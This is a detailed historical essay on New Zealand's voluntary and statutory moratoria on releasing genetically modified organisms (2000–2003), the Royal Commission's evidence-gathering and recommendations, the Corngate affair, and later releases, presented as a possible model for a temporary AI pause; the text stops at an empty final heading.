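# New Zealand's moratorium and Royal Commission on genetic modification (2000–2003) as a model for an AI pause

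## Why New Zealand paused, and how the two moratoria worked

Between June 2000 and October 2003, New Zealand held back the release of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) while a public inquiry took evidence and the government then changed the law. A GMO is a living thing whose genes have been altered by laboratory techniques, or a descendant that has inherited the alteration. The inquiry was a Royal Commission, New Zealand's highest form of public inquiry. A Royal Commission is independent and can require people to give evidence, but its recommendations are not binding.

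New Zealand paused twice. Under the first pause, the voluntary moratorium, research bodies and companies promised not to apply for permission. Parliament then imposed the second, the statutory moratorium, through an act that set its end date. The episode is a candidate model for a temporary pause on AI because such a pause could also be tied to an inquiry and have a fixed end.

### A farming country and its regulator

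New Zealand had about four million people and depended unusually heavily on farming and forestry. Together with the industries that process their products, these made up 14% of the economy, and biological products made up 55% of exports, with dairy alone at 22% (Pollak 2003, *Clean, Green and Genetically Modified?*). If gene technology was about to change agriculture everywhere, adopting it late would hurt a country like this, and the government was counting on biotechnology for growth even though the sector employed only about 3,900 people. But exporters also traded on a "clean, green" image, and many consumers in Europe and Japan were refusing GM food. New Zealanders also had long experience of introduced species that they could not get rid of. The usual example is the Australian possum, which eats native plants and spreads tuberculosis to cattle.

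The Hazardous Substances and New Organisms (HSNO) Act 1996 governed GMOs and took effect for new organisms in July 1998. Anyone who wanted to develop, test, import or release a GMO needed approval from the Environmental Risk Management Authority (ERMA), a board of six to eight people. The Minister for the Environment appointed its members but could not direct their decisions. Before 1998, an expert group with no statutory powers vetted proposals, and privately funded researchers could choose whether to submit theirs.

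ERMA dealt with three kinds of activity. Laboratory work took place inside a secured building. A field test could happen outdoors, in conditions like those the organism would eventually live in, but the experimenter had to be able to retrieve or destroy the organism and all its heritable material at the end. In *Genetic Modification Summit*, Hobbs (2001), then environment minister, described a field test of modified pine trees. The approval allowed at most 330 trees. Staff counted them when they left the laboratory and again at planting, removed any male cones as soon as they saw them, and had to destroy most of the trees by the age of six. Hobbs complained that people confused this with foreign "field trials", in which modified crops grow in open, farm-like fields.

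The third activity was release, which meant letting the organism out of containment into the environment. ERMA could approve or decline a release, but it could not attach conditions. Once ERMA approved a release, the organism no longer counted as "new" and the HSNO Act stopped applying to it, as a later Ministry for the Environment paper explained. This made a release hard to reverse legally as well as biologically. ERMA had never approved one. According to the Ministry's public leaflet *Genetic modification* (2001), all the modified plants and animals in the country were in laboratories or field tests, although shops sold imported processed food with GM ingredients and doctors prescribed insulin made with the technology.

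### The bargain of 1999

A run of disputes in 1999 brought the issue into national politics. Pollak lists several of them. Regulators approved field tests of sheep engineered to produce a cystic fibrosis drug in their milk, and researchers applied to run similar tests on dairy cows; some Māori leaders and others objected to putting human genes into animals. The Green Party released documents suggesting that a company had tried to hide deformities in its modified salmon. ERMA disclosed that the netting around an earlier trial of modified canola had holes in it, so pollen might have escaped. Activists calling themselves the Wild Greens destroyed a plot of modified potatoes at a government research institute.

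These episodes damaged confidence in the people running the tests and in those supervising them, though none was a proven escape. Two years later, the Cabinet paper *Royal Commission on Genetic Modification*, from the Office of the Minister for the Environment, reported no known escape in thirteen years of field research.

The Greens campaigned in the 1999 election for a commission of inquiry, with the country's 1970s inquiry into nuclear power as their precedent. Labour won office in coalition with the Alliance, a smaller party to its left, and relied on the Greens in budget and confidence votes. The Greens made the inquiry a condition of that support. The Greens, the Alliance and Greenpeace also wanted a moratorium on field trials. Labour would accept an inquiry but resisted the moratorium, arguing that it would interfere with research. In December 1999 the new government committed to a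 Royal Commission and to a halt on commercial planting while the commission sat, but left the question of field trials open.

### The voluntary moratorium

The first proposal came from the Life Sciences Network, a body representing biotechnology companies and research groups, which offered in February 2000 to hold back applications for commercial release during the inquiry. The New Zealand Government's *Moratorium Offer Appreciated* (2000) welcomed the offer, which did not extend to field trials. The government wanted a broader moratorium. When it named the commissioners in April, it announced in its *Royal Commission On Genetic Modification* (2000) that it would negotiate one covering releases and, with some exemptions, field tests. Hobbs justified this by saying that a general release might be irreversible, and that the country should keep its options open until the government had considered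 the Commission's findings.

In *Royal Commission Into GM*, Hobbs gave three reasons for seeking a voluntary moratorium instead of legislation. Legislation might take longer and delay the inquiry. A bill would also go to a select committee, where the parties would rehearse arguments that belonged before the Commission. Finally, she argued, people who had agreed to a moratorium were more likely to keep to it. Greenpeace's statement *Voluntary Moratorium on GE* (2000) called the arrangement a poor start because it did not ban field trials.

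By June the "major potential applicants" had agreed, according to the New Zealand Government's *Moratorium On Genetic Modification*. The New Zealand Gazette's *Voluntary moratorium discussed between government and persons involved, gm organisms* gives the exact terms. The moratorium began on 14 June 2000 and was to end on 31 August 2001. It covered applications to field test a GMO, import one for release, or release one from containment. People complied by not submitting these applications to ERMA. Field tests that already had approval continued under closer inspection.

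For a new field test, a researcher could ask the Minister for the Environment for an exemption. The proposal had to meet strict containment rules, and it also had to satisfy at least one of four conditions:

- it involved fermenting more than 10 litres of micro-organisms in highly secure containment;
- it had a medical purpose and was needed to continue existing work or to develop and test new therapies;
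- waiting until after August 2001 would create a substantial risk of losing scientific knowledge or potential benefits to health, the environment or commerce;
- a delay would reduce the value of a substantial investment already made.

The last two are generous, and many established research programmes could have argued for one or the other. But an exemption only allowed the researcher to apply, and ERMA still had to decide on the application. There were no exemptions for releases.

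The notice described the moratorium as a voluntary commitment with "no legal status or binding effect", and provided no remedy for a breach. It also reserved the government's right to legislate if anyone broke the commitment, or for any other reason the government thought relevant.

At least one applicant did more than the moratorium's terms required. Forest Research (2000) had two applications before ERMA for trials of modified trees, with public hearings due in early November. On 31 October 2000 it announced that the hearings would go ahead but that it would delay the trials until the Commission had finished and the moratorium had lifted. Its chief executive said the institute wanted "to be seen to be acting responsibly". In the same statement, the institute said it did not think the trials posed any significant risk.

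The government had set the moratorium to end on 31 August 2001, three months after the Commission was due to report, so that ministers could consider the findings before anyone applied. But the Commission asked for more time and reported almost two months late, on 27 July, which left ministers only five weeks. The notice contained no mechanism for moving the end date, so the government depended on the industry under inquiry to agree to an extension. The Life Sciences Network offered to continue the moratorium until midnight on 31 October, and ministers thanked it in the New Zealand Government's *Voluntary GM moratorium extended* (2001).

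### The 2002 act and the gap before it

On 30 October 2001, a day before the voluntary moratorium expired, Prime Minister Helen Clark announced that field tests could resume under tighter rules and that the government would legislate to stop releases for two more years. The Commission had not asked for this legislation. Ministers called the two years the "constraint period". The New Zealand Government's *Frequently asked questions about GM decisions* (2001) explained that the government chose legislation over another voluntary moratorium because it believed only legislation could ensure that nobody applied before the law changes and research were in place.

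The law took nearly seven months to enact. Parliament gave the bill its third reading on 22 May 2002, and it received royal assent on 27 May and came into force the next day. (Pollak gives 21 May as the date of passage, but that was when Parliament split the bill off from a larger one.) The New Zealand Parliament's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms (Genetically Modified Organisms) Amendment Act 2002* (2002) barred ERMA from considering or approving applications to import GMOs for release or to release them from containment, "from 29 October 2001 to the close of 29 October 2003".

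It allowed field tests, but ERMA had to weigh additional matters before approving one, such as whether a less harmful method would achieve the same research goal. It also required controls to ensure that all heritable material was removed or destroyed afterwards. ERMA had to review every field test it had approved since 29 October 2001 and cancel any approval that the new criteria would have ruled out. The Crown owed no compensation for these cancellations.

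The exceptions to the release ban were narrow. Under the bill, as described in the Finance and Expenditure Committee's *Hazardous Substances And New Organisms* notice, an applicant could still seek to release a GMO with direct medical benefits for people or animals after showing that it could not persist in the environment beyond the patient. According to the Cabinet paper, this exception was intended for vaccines against cholera and rotavirus. ERMA had already announced in 2000 that an oral cholera vaccine would come off the market because it contained live GMOs and had never gone through ERMA's process. The HSNO Act's existing emergency provisions also remained available.

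It is less clear what held releases back between 31 October 2001 and 28 May 2002. The Cabinet paper had warned that once the promise lapsed, ERMA would have a legal duty to process any application it received, and the minister could not tell it to stop. The proposed solution was to backdate the law. Clark adopted it, saying in a statement printed by the NZ Herald that the law would take effect from the day of the announcement so that nobody could slip an application in first. But the bill still had to pass, and that was in some doubt. Reuters (2001) counted 59 coalition votes in a 120-seat parliament, and reported that some of Labour's Māori members were unhappy about genetic modification altogether and that the Greens refused to guarantee their seven votes. Taylor reported that the National and ACT parties opposed the bill in committee as bad for biotechnology.

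Backdating could stop a pending application but could not have recalled an organism already released. The main safeguard was probably that nobody had anything to release. Clark said the government's inquiries had found no proposals ready, and Hobbs said in November that ERMA had never received a release application under the HSNO Act. The published statements do not establish whether the applicants gave any further private assurance, or what ERMA would have done with an application lodged in, say, January 2002.

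The moratorium's ending was simpler, since it needed no vote in Parliament. Ministers had considered requiring one, but decided against it because Parliament would be very unlikely to let such a law lapse without debate anyway. Industry had told officials it feared an indefinite extension, but under this arrangement anyone who wanted the moratorium to continue had to win a new decision from Parliament. On 28 October 2003 the New Zealand Government's *New GM legislation in force as moratorium expires* (2003) confirmed that the moratorium would expire automatically as an amended HSNO Act took effect.

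| Period | First day | Last day | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary moratorium | 14 June 2000 | 31 October 2001 | about 16 months |
| Gap, later covered by backdating | 1 November 2001 | 27 May 2002 | just under 7 months |
| Statutory moratorium in force | 28 May 2002 | 29 October 2003 | about 17 months |
| Whole episode | 14 June 2000 | 29 October 2003 | about 40 months |

Only the promise was in place while the Royal Commission sat. Parliament passed the ban almost ten months after the Commission had reported, but because the ban was backdated, it lasted two full years on paper. This makes the two pauses easy to confuse, and a common account wrongly places the legislation during the inquiry. Even a government text, *Next steps*, carried on the news site Scoop, blurred the sequence by dating Parliament's agreement to the constraint period to 2001.

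### Why a promise was enough

The promise held, at least for releases, and was easy to keep because there were few people to persuade. The government could reach agreement with what the Ministry for the Environment's *Royal Commission on Genetic Modification* called the main scientific and commercial organisations in the field, and a single network could offer an extension on behalf of the industry. Hobbs counted only six field tests in progress in November 2001. Many of the likely applicants also had good reason not to embarrass the minister because they depended on public money, though the exact share is hard to determine.

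The HSNO Act mattered more, because it already made it illegal to release a GMO without ERMA's approval. Participants in the moratorium only had to promise not to apply for that approval. If a company had broken the promise, ERMA would have received its application before any GMO reached a field, and would still have had to assess it while the government decided whether to carry out its threat to legislate. A company therefore could not have gained a lead by quietly breaking the promise.

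Holding off on releases also required little sacrifice, as officials expected most work on farm and forest organisms to stay in contained field tests for at least two more years. Pausing field tests would do more harm, which the exemptions were meant to reduce. The voluntary moratorium is therefore good evidence that a small, already regulated group will keep a promise to wait when its members are not yet ready to move. It did not test whether an applicant with a finished product and a waiting market would have kept the same promise.

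## How the Royal Commission took evidence and reached its conclusion

While the voluntary moratorium ran, four commissioners took evidence on what New Zealand should do about genetic modification (GM). The Minister for the Environment chose them, with some input from the Greens. Sir Thomas Eichelbaum, Chief Justice until 1999, chaired the commission. The others were Richard Randerson, an Anglican bishop with a long interest in social policy; Jean Fleming, a reproductive biologist at the University of Otago; and Jacqueline Allan, a Māori general practitioner in South Auckland. None had a record of involvement in the GM debate, though Fleming had held a fellowship in a genetic engineering laboratory in Melbourne in 1987.

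Labour and the Greens negotiated the terms of reference for the Royal Commission on Genetic Modification at length. The final text, called the warrant, appears in *Context and process*, an appendix to the Commission's report. The commissioners had to report on New Zealand's strategic options and on any desirable changes to its laws, policies and institutions. They could also look into 14 listed matters, including liability, patents and the Crown's duties under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. The warrant required them to consult the public and to engage with Māori "in a manner that specifically provides for their needs".

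The Commission's brief was much wider than usual. Pollak, a Californian policy researcher who studied the Commission on a fellowship in 2003, noted that most New Zealand commissions investigate a particular event, such as a plane crash. The last broad policy inquiry had reported in 1988, and few officials remembered how to run one. Cabinet budgeted NZ$4.8 million in April 2000 and had to raise this to $6.2 million by August, though the Commission spent $4.9 million. It had to build its own hearing room because no courtroom was free.

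### Six channels of evidence

The Commission first ordered background papers on nine topics from outside experts. It then held three days of open meetings in Wellington to find out which questions people wanted it to answer. It gathered its main evidence through six channels.

| Channel | Dates | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Formal hearings | October 2000 to March 2001 | 107 Interested Persons over 58 days |
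| Public meetings | September to November 2000 | 15 meetings, total attendance about 1,250 |
| Written submissions | closed 1 December 2000 | 10,904 |
| Māori programme | July 2000 to April 2001 | 28 workshops and 12 hui |
| Youth forum | 5 March 2001 | 99 people aged 12 to 25 |
| Telephone survey | March to April 2001 | 1,153 people |

The Commission gave 117 applicants Interested Person status, but only 107 of them filed evidence. Published counts of the people heard at the hearings differ. The figure is "some 300" in the Commission's appendix, about 330 in the press release *Formal Hearings Concluded Today* (Scoop, 2001), and about 400 in a later note, *About the Royal Commission on Genetic Modification* (Scoop).

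The formal hearings were the part of the inquiry most like a trial. By law, anyone with an interest in the inquiry beyond that of the general public had a right to be heard. The Commission considered 292 applications and turned down many well-informed people because it held that strong concern alone did not count as such an interest. Most of the successful applicants were organisations, such as research institutes, biotechnology companies, farming bodies and environmental groups.

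Each Interested Person had 80 minutes for its own witnesses, cross-examination by other parties and questions from the commissioners. Parties filed their evidence in advance, and the Commission aimed to put it online ten working days before the hearing so that opponents could prepare. Anyone who wanted to cross-examine had to give three days' notice. The Commission never refused a request to cross-examine, though it sometimes limited the time. Eichelbaum argued that these limits also stopped the better-funded parties from dominating.

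Parties on the same side worked together. Six organic farming organisations presented jointly over three days. The Life Sciences Network, which had made the original moratorium offer, coordinated the scientists who favoured GM and led the cross-examination of the technology's critics.

The public meetings were less formal. People sat at tables and wrote one idea on each card, then shuffled the cards, read out one another's and sorted them into piles with an agreed summary. The organisers hoped this would keep people from trading insults. An open-floor session followed. Even so, Randerson remembered the meetings as feeling like "a rally by the Greens".

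The Māori programme started with a planning hui in Rotorua, where participants asked for independence from government agencies. The Commission hired an outside consultant to manage the programme. Workshops explained how to make a submission, and speakers at the regional hui then had 15 minutes each, in Māori or English. Most opposed GM. Speakers at every hui condemned the mixing of human genes with those of other species, and many complained that the government was going ahead without the consultation the Treaty required. In April 2001, participants at a national hui called for a country free of genetic engineering and gave the commissioners 16 recommendations.

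The youth forum mattered least. Eighty places went to the first applicants and twenty to the winners of an essay competition. The participants cared more about medical ethics and altering human beings than about food safety, which surprised some commissioners. But one commissioner told Pollak that the forum "added no new arguments, no new evidence".

### The submissions and the survey

The written submissions overwhelmingly opposed GM. The Royal Commission on Genetic Modification's *Outcomes of Consultation* classes 64.8% of them as strongly against GM and another 27.3% as tending against, or 92% in all. Fewer than 2% leaned in favour. Of the 9,695 submitters who commented on what New Zealand should do, 56% wanted no GM in the country, and only 8% asked for a continued moratorium while research went on.

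The commissioners doubted that the people they had heard from were typical. Submitters had chosen to take part, and some had used one-page templates from Greenpeace and the campaign group GE-Free New Zealand. The Royal Commission on Genetic Modification's *Report* (2001) adds that people who favoured GM may have felt uncomfortable speaking at some of the public meetings. The commissioners therefore paid a research firm to telephone a representative sample. Interviewers said who had commissioned the survey only if someone asked at the end.

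The survey also found that the public leaned against GM, but opinion varied by use. Clear majorities disapproved of GM in processed food and animal research, while majorities approved of it in medicine and plant research.

The submissions and the survey conflict less than they seem to, because analysts sorted each submission by its overall stance, while survey respondents judged eight uses separately. Many submitters wrote mainly about GM food, which survey respondents also disliked. But the survey's stated objectives did not include finding out which policy people wanted. It could not show whether most New Zealanders would accept controlled releases or would prefer to confine GM to the laboratory, and this was the main point in dispute.

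The commissioners did not intend to treat submissions as votes, and they stressed in their report that the government had asked them for an independent investigation, not a referendum. Three of them told Pollak that the many near-identical submissions had added little to their thinking.

### Why the hearings counted most

All four commissioners told Pollak that the formal hearings had been especially useful for working through disputed claims. Fleming said the public meetings gave "a flavour of the major issues", whereas at the hearings the commissioners could get evidence "in a scientific way and debate it". They examined the case of tryptophan, a dietary supplement that poisoned thousands of people in 1989. The manufacturer had used GM bacteria, and opponents of GM often cited the case as proof of danger. The commissioners reached no firm conclusion about the cause but clearly doubted that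 GM was to blame. Two of them also remembered a presentation on how the risk of cross-pollination varies by crop. It seems to have encouraged the view that regulators could handle each case separately.

Cross-examination can test a claim about how far pollen travels, but it does little to settle whether putting a human gene into a cow is wrong. Moral objections like this came mostly through the hui and public meetings. Allan said the strength of feeling there led the commissioners to give these concerns more space in the report. The commission also recommended that researchers avoid modifying animals that people normally eat, largely because of Māori objections.

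Eichelbaum had told his colleagues not to discuss their views until they had heard all the evidence. When the four met at a country house to compare conclusions, they quickly agreed that no blanket answer would do, whether a ban or a full commitment to GM. Allan was "quite stunned" by how close their views were, though the details took another three months.

Randerson dated this meeting to the end of March 2001, before the national hui of 6–8 April and before the survey interviews had finished. That does not fit the rule about waiting for all the evidence, but he was speaking two years later and may have been wrong by a week or two.

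### "Preserving opportunities"

The Commission delivered its report on 27 July 2001, and the government published it three days later. The report ran to 464 pages with three volumes of appendices, according to the Ministry for the Environment. Its theme was "preserving opportunities". The commissioners regarded GM as a tool that people could use well or badly, so they wanted regulators to weigh the risks and benefits of each proposed use. They thought the existing system was basically sound and ERMA was competent. They also wanted GM, conventional and organic farming to continue side by side.

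There were 49 recommendations. The main ones were:

- **Conditional release.** ERMA should be able to approve a release subject to controls, which the HSNO Act did not then allow.
- **A political decision on the first crop.** Before the first release of a GM crop, the Minister for the Environment should take over the decision from ERMA and assess its effect on the whole strategy.
- **Coexistence.** Regulators should be able to keep particular GM crops out of districts where they would threaten established non-GM growers. The Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry should develop a code on the distances between crops.
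- **New institutions.** A Bioethics Council should advise on ethical and cultural questions, and a Parliamentary Commissioner on Biotechnology should act as an independent watchdog.
- **The Treaty.** Decision-makers under the HSNO Act should "give effect" to the principles of the Treaty, instead of merely taking them into account.
- **Research.** ERMA should require studies of effects on soil and ecosystems before approving a GM crop, while low-risk laboratory work should face less paperwork.

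The commissioners recommended no change to the rules on liability for the time being. *Review of the Forty-Nine Recommendations* (McGuinness, White and Versteeg, 2008) treated the recommendations as a package of safeguards that accompanied the Commission's openness to GM. On this reading, a government that accepted the openness without the safeguards would be changing the advice. The government later adopted most of the recommendations but rejected several, including the one for a ministerial decision on the first crop.

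Research institutes and conventional farming groups welcomed the report. The Association of Crown Research Institutes' *Royal Commission Offers Sound Path Forward On GM* (2001) predicted that most New Zealanders would find the report acceptable. Green co-leader Jeanette Fitzsimons said her party had been ready to compromise but the report "goes too far". An organic farming spokesman was "staggered" by it. Others called it fence-sitting, but Prime Minister Helen Clark rejected that description at a press conference that Scoop covered.

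### The criticisms

Pollak judged the Commission largely successful because it had influenced policy, conducted itself fairly and given the government political cover for a contentious decision. His evaluation is the fullest available, but he interviewed only a small share of the participants, and his host in New Zealand was the Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry, which had a direct interest in the subject. He also could not show whether the inquiry had changed anyone's mind, because nobody had repeated the survey afterwards. The commissioners disagreed about this. Allan thought the process had built a consensus on medical and laboratory uses, while Fleming sometimes feared that it had divided the country.

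Critics complained that the commissioners had made their conclusion look moderate by placing it between two extremes, a country with no GM material and one with no restrictions. Clark used the same contrast in her statement, published by Scoop as *Report of the Royal Commission on GM* (2001). More than 5,000 submitters had asked for the first extreme, a total ban, but the organised opponents mostly accepted GM in medicine and contained research, and no organised supporter was asking for an end to regulation.

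The more realistic alternative was to allow contained work and keep a moratorium on releases. The commissioners acknowledged many intermediate positions, but their concluding chapter gave only the two extremes as "positions we did not choose". Pollak accepted that a direct comparison with a continued moratorium would have been more persuasive, but he considered its absence a fault of presentation because the relevant arguments appeared elsewhere in the report. That seems too generous, because whether to continue the pause was the most immediate decision facing ministers, and they had to piece together the Commission's reasons for not recommending it.

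More seriously, one published critique accused the commissioners of leaving out evidence of hazard, relying on weak assurances from the industry and making false statements of their own. The commissioners set out to correct what they saw as anti-GM myths, and Fleming said they had "put to bed a whole lot" of them. They maintained that they had followed the evidence. Pollak found no systematic bias in how they ran the hearings, and both sides had brought in overseas experts. But he did not check the disputed scientific passages, so his finding does not settle whether the report was accurate.

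Many Māori participants felt that the commissioners had listened politely and then set their views aside. One critic objected that officials treat everything Māori say, even about genetics, as "cultural" rather than scientific or intellectual. Others said they had lacked the time and money to study the subject properly. In reply, Pollak pointed to Allan's place on the Commission, the use of marae (Māori meeting places) and the recommendations that came out of the hui. He conceded that such consultation could not satisfy people who understood the Treaty to entitle them to share in the decision. Māori individuals and organisations also made 15 applications for Interested Person status, the form of participation that mattered most, but only seven succeeded, out of 117 Interested Persons in total.

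Critics argued that new research soon made the Commission's evidence out of date. Pollak agreed that any inquiry into a fast-moving science describes it at only one point in time. But he doubted that the new findings would have changed the conclusion, because the commissioners had left regulators to assess particular risks, and regulators could use the latest evidence. Allan pointed out that some of the new research supported GM, because techniques had become more precise.

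### Corngate

The best-known dispute over the Commission's evidence concerned a shipment of sweet corn seed. In November 2000, tests on seed that Novartis had imported from the United States found signs of GM material. According to an EBSCO reference article, officials stopped further planting and ordered more tests, but the laboratories disagreed. In December, ERMA judged that the results did not prove contamination and that any GM content was below 0.04%. Even a trace would have been a legal problem, because nobody had approval to release GM corn.

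Some of the seed had already been planted. The government considered telling the public immediately and having the plants destroyed, but did neither. It announced possible contamination at a news conference on 19 December, and few people noticed.

Officials briefed the Commission in writing and in person in February and March 2001. By Pollak's account, they said that GM corn seed had come into the country by accident and that growers had planted it. They described the risks as low, though the corn might have pollinated other crops. They warned that this would probably happen again, and that planned tests could never guarantee completely GM-free seed. The commissioners mentioned the problem only briefly in their report.

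The affair became a scandal in July 2002, during an election campaign, when the journalist Nicky Hager published *Seeds of Distrust* and a television interviewer surprised Clark with questions about it. Publicity for the book, which GMWatch reposted as *Novartis PR regularly consulted on secret cover up of Novartis seed contamination*, alleged that thousands of GM plants had grown in three regions and that the government had hidden this from the public and the Commission. The government replied in *Government Upfront On Corn Seed*, published on Scoop, that it had announced the matter in 2000 and that the tests had never established any GM content.

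Pollak found that officials had given the Commission virtually everything relevant to policy. They told the commissioners that the planned tests would let through seed with up to 0.5% GM content. Their main omission was that this threshold might conflict with the HSNO Act, which they did not publicly acknowledge until the following year. The charge that they misled the Commission is therefore weak. If Pollak's account is right, officials spoke more plainly to the Commission in 2001 than ministers did to voters in 2002.

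The public had more reason to complain. By the December news conference, the public meetings were over and the deadline for written submissions had passed. A central assumption of the Commission's strategy was that GM and GM-free farming could coexist, and the contaminated corn seed was a practical test of it. People who might have cited the corn as evidence against coexistence had lost their main opportunities to do so.

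A parliamentary committee examined the affair in 2003. By then there was apparently no seed left to test, according to GE-Free New Zealand's evidence in Scoop's *Corngate Commission told*. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Historic GM incidents* still describes the contamination as suspected. It also records later cases with firmer evidence, including GM sweet corn grown in Gisborne and found in exports to Japan in 2003. Gisborne was one of the three regions named in the publicity for Hager's book.

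## How the government decided, and what followed the end of the moratorium

On 30 October 2001, ministers responded to the Royal Commission by announcing the constraint period and tighter rules for field tests. In November they went through its 49 recommendations one at a time and accepted most of them, at least in name. Scoop's *Summary Of Government's RCGM Decisions* lists the results.

Ministers readily accepted the practical advice about laboratories. They agreed to simplify the approval of low-risk research, to let institutions' own safety committees approve imports of low-risk organisms, and to put at least one Māori member on each committee. They also told officials to work out a system of conditional release by the end of April 2002.

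In many other cases ministers accepted only the "intent" of a recommendation, which they then defined themselves. The Commission had advised researchers who wanted animals to produce human proteins to use species that people do not eat. Ministers took the intent to be preventing modified animals from accidentally entering the food chain, and decided that nothing more was needed. But the advice drew heavily on Māori objections to mixing human genes with those of other species, and food controls do not address those objections.

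### Four safeguards that fell away

The Commission had recommended that the Minister for the Environment, rather than ERMA, decide whether to approve the first GM crop. Ministers declined to commit themselves, arguing that a promise made before anyone had applied would look like predetermination. They kept the power to "call in" an application and agreed to extend it to cases with significant cultural, ethical or spiritual effects. By December 2003, Pollak thought the government was unlikely to follow the recommendation.

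The government relied on the constraint period instead. The Commission's check would have stayed in place until there was an actual crop to decide on, however many years that took, whereas the constraint period ended on a fixed date, and no crop had appeared by then. The decision then went back to the regulator, although the Commission had considered it too important for a regulator to make.

The Commission had recommended that the HSNO Act require decision-makers to give effect to the Treaty's principles. Ministers made a weaker commitment, to amend the act so that it "more appropriately reflects" the Treaty relationship, and invited a Māori reference group to help. The act still requires decision-makers only to take the principles into account.

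A plan to protect GM-free honey went to the Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry for study, with a report due by 30 March 2003. The government never created the fourth safeguard, a Parliamentary Commissioner on Biotechnology.

Ministers eventually went further than the Commission on liability. The Commission had recommended no change for the time being, and ministers agreed but ordered more work during the constraint period. The 2003 act then introduced a new form of liability.

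### What the two years bought

Hobbs defended the statutory moratorium as a way to allow time to strengthen the law and prepare for applications. When it expired, she listed what the government had done in that time. Her list and Pollak's assessment, published five weeks later, show fairly well what was ready.

| Task | Position at the end of October 2003 |
|---|---|
| Amending the HSNO Act | Finished, and in force as the moratorium expired |
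| Bioethics Council | Set up |
| Reviewing and preparing ERMA | Ministers considered it ready; reviews had found problems in its coordination with the enforcement agency |
| Research on environmental and social effects | Under way, at about NZ$7 million a year |
| Rules for GM and non-GM crops to coexist | Unfinished |

The government had also published a biotechnology strategy and raised public funding for organic farming from about $0.8 million to $3 million a year.

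Coexistence between GM and non-GM crops was the serious gap, because the Commission's strategy of "preserving opportunities" depended on it. Officials were supposed to study separation distances between crops, labels for GM seed, a mediation service for neighbouring growers and the effects on honey. Pollak found that nobody had settled who would pay to keep crops apart. Organic certifiers accepted no GM content, yet some cross-pollination might be unavoidable. It was also still unclear how the HSNO Act and the Biosecurity Act applied to plants grown from accidentally contaminated seed, as in Corngate.

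Two more years might not have closed this gap. Ministers had asked for the work to go "as far as practicable in the absence of releases". Researchers could measure how far pollen travelled in contained tests or borrow results from abroad, but they could not watch New Zealand growers, insurers and exporters deal with a commercial GM crop while the law barred one.

### Conditional release and its tests

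Under the amended act, ERMA could approve a release subject to controls on where and how people used the organism. It could, for example, require monitoring or restrict planting to one region. A conditionally released organism remained "new" in law, so ERMA kept its authority over it.

An application must first meet minimum standards. The regulator must decline an organism that is likely to significantly displace native species within their natural habitat, significantly degrade natural habitats, or do significant harm to human health or to the country's inherent genetic diversity. It must also decline one that is likely to cause disease, unless that is the purpose of bringing it in. An applicant cannot make up for failing any of these standards by promising large benefits.

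The regulator can approve an organism that passes only if its benefits outweigh its adverse effects, including economic ones, and it must take into account the need for caution where the science is uncertain. For a conditional release, it considers the organism together with the proposed controls, so a crop that would be too risky to grow without limits on location might be acceptable if confined to one valley. The public can make submissions on the application.

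Much of this depends on judgement. Pollak noted that many of the effects were hard to measure or compare, and that ERMA was under pressure to consider a wider range of risks without becoming too risk-averse. Without clear guidelines its decisions could look arbitrary, but detailed rules would leave it little room to treat cases differently. Applicants in 2003 could read the tests but had no earlier decision on a crop to show how strictly ERMA would apply them.

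According to the New Zealand Government, an individual who broke the conditions could be fined $500,000. A company could be fined $10 million, three times its commercial gain from the breach, or 10% of its turnover, whichever was largest. Anyone harmed by a breach could claim compensation without proving negligence.

That last rule, known as strict liability, applied only where someone had broken the law. An organic grower who lost certification because of a neighbour's pollen could not rely on it if the neighbour had followed every condition.

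### The exit

The Greens had made the inquiry a condition of supporting Labour in 1999. In 2002 they said they would not support a government that let the moratorium expire, but Labour refused to extend it. In that July's election, held during the Corngate scandal, the Greens went from seven seats to nine. They still had less influence than before, because Labour governed with the small Progressive party and relied on the centrist United Future in confidence votes.

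A poll in August 2003 found that 68.6% of respondents wanted the moratorium extended, but it expired on schedule two months later.

Because the moratorium expired automatically, ministers did not have to hold a vote and defend it against that figure. A vote would probably not have changed the outcome. National and ACT, the main parties to Labour's right, had opposed the moratorium from the start, so parties willing to let it end held a large majority in the new Parliament. Voters who wanted an extension could have made it their priority at the election fifteen months earlier, but most of them evidently voted on other issues.

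Hobbs promised that "the floodgates will not suddenly open". She was right, to a degree that neither side seems to have expected.

### What New Zealand has released since

New Zealand has still not approved the release of a GM crop. The releases it has approved were of medicines and vaccines. The first was in 2008, when ERMA conditionally approved a live modified vaccine against horse influenza. The Environmental Protection Authority (EPA), which took over ERMA's work in 2011, later approved a modified virus for a liver cancer trial and at least one Covid-19 vaccine made from a modified virus.

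These approvals show that an applicant can pass the tests, but only in the easiest cases. A vaccine virus that cannot spread from the patient hardly threatens native habitats, and it has no neighbouring plants to contaminate. Clover or pine is a harder case because it has to grow outdoors, often for years, among related plants.

No regulator has turned down a GM crop under the 2003 tests, so the record cannot show how hard they are to pass. Developers may have judged the attempt too expensive or had nothing they wanted to sell, and the record fits either reason equally well. The usual explanation for the missing crops is the strictness of the law. William Rolleston, who chairs the research body Genomics Aotearoa, said in CountryWide's *Is stalled gene tech bill leaving NZ behind?* in July 2026 that the technology was "not banned" but that the rules were so difficult and expensive that they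 amounted to a moratorium. Baal, in *Gene tech law rewrite has a gaping ethics gap*, likewise reported that the HSNO Act had long had a reputation as one of the most restrictive regimes in the OECD, the group of mostly rich democracies.

Export demand is the second possible explanation. Many of New Zealand's customers resisted GM food in 2003, and the country exports most of what it farms, so it had good reason to avoid upsetting them. The organic sector is now worth $1.2 billion, half of it from exports, according to Steele (2026), in *Political parties negotiate on controversial Gene Technology Bill, as progress stalls*. The costs of a first GM crop would also fall partly on exporters who had not planted it. This explanation may soon be properly tested, because Europe, according to Rolleston, moved to deregulate gene editing in plants two weeks before he spoke.

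For most of the period, there were also few GM crops suited to New Zealand farms. The GM crops that succeeded abroad were mainly soybeans, maize, cotton and canola, modified to survive weedkiller or resist insects, while New Zealand's main crop is grass for cows and sheep. This has changed somewhat. Rolleston gave three examples of work in progress on local problems: a high-tannin clover that would reduce greenhouse gases from livestock, a sterile Douglas fir that could not spread as a weed, and a genetic method of eliminating possums.

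Public opposition is harder to separate from the other factors because it works largely through them. It makes exporters nervous and politicians slow to relax the law, and some local councils have used their powers to keep GMOs out of their districts.

None of these explanations alone accounts for the more than two decades without a crop. Together, these factors made it unattractive to go first, because the first developer would have paid to find out how the tests worked without being sure of finding buyers, while competitors learned from the result for free. The moratorium itself explains very little, since nobody had applied to release a crop before it began or rushed to apply when it ended.

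### The institutions fade

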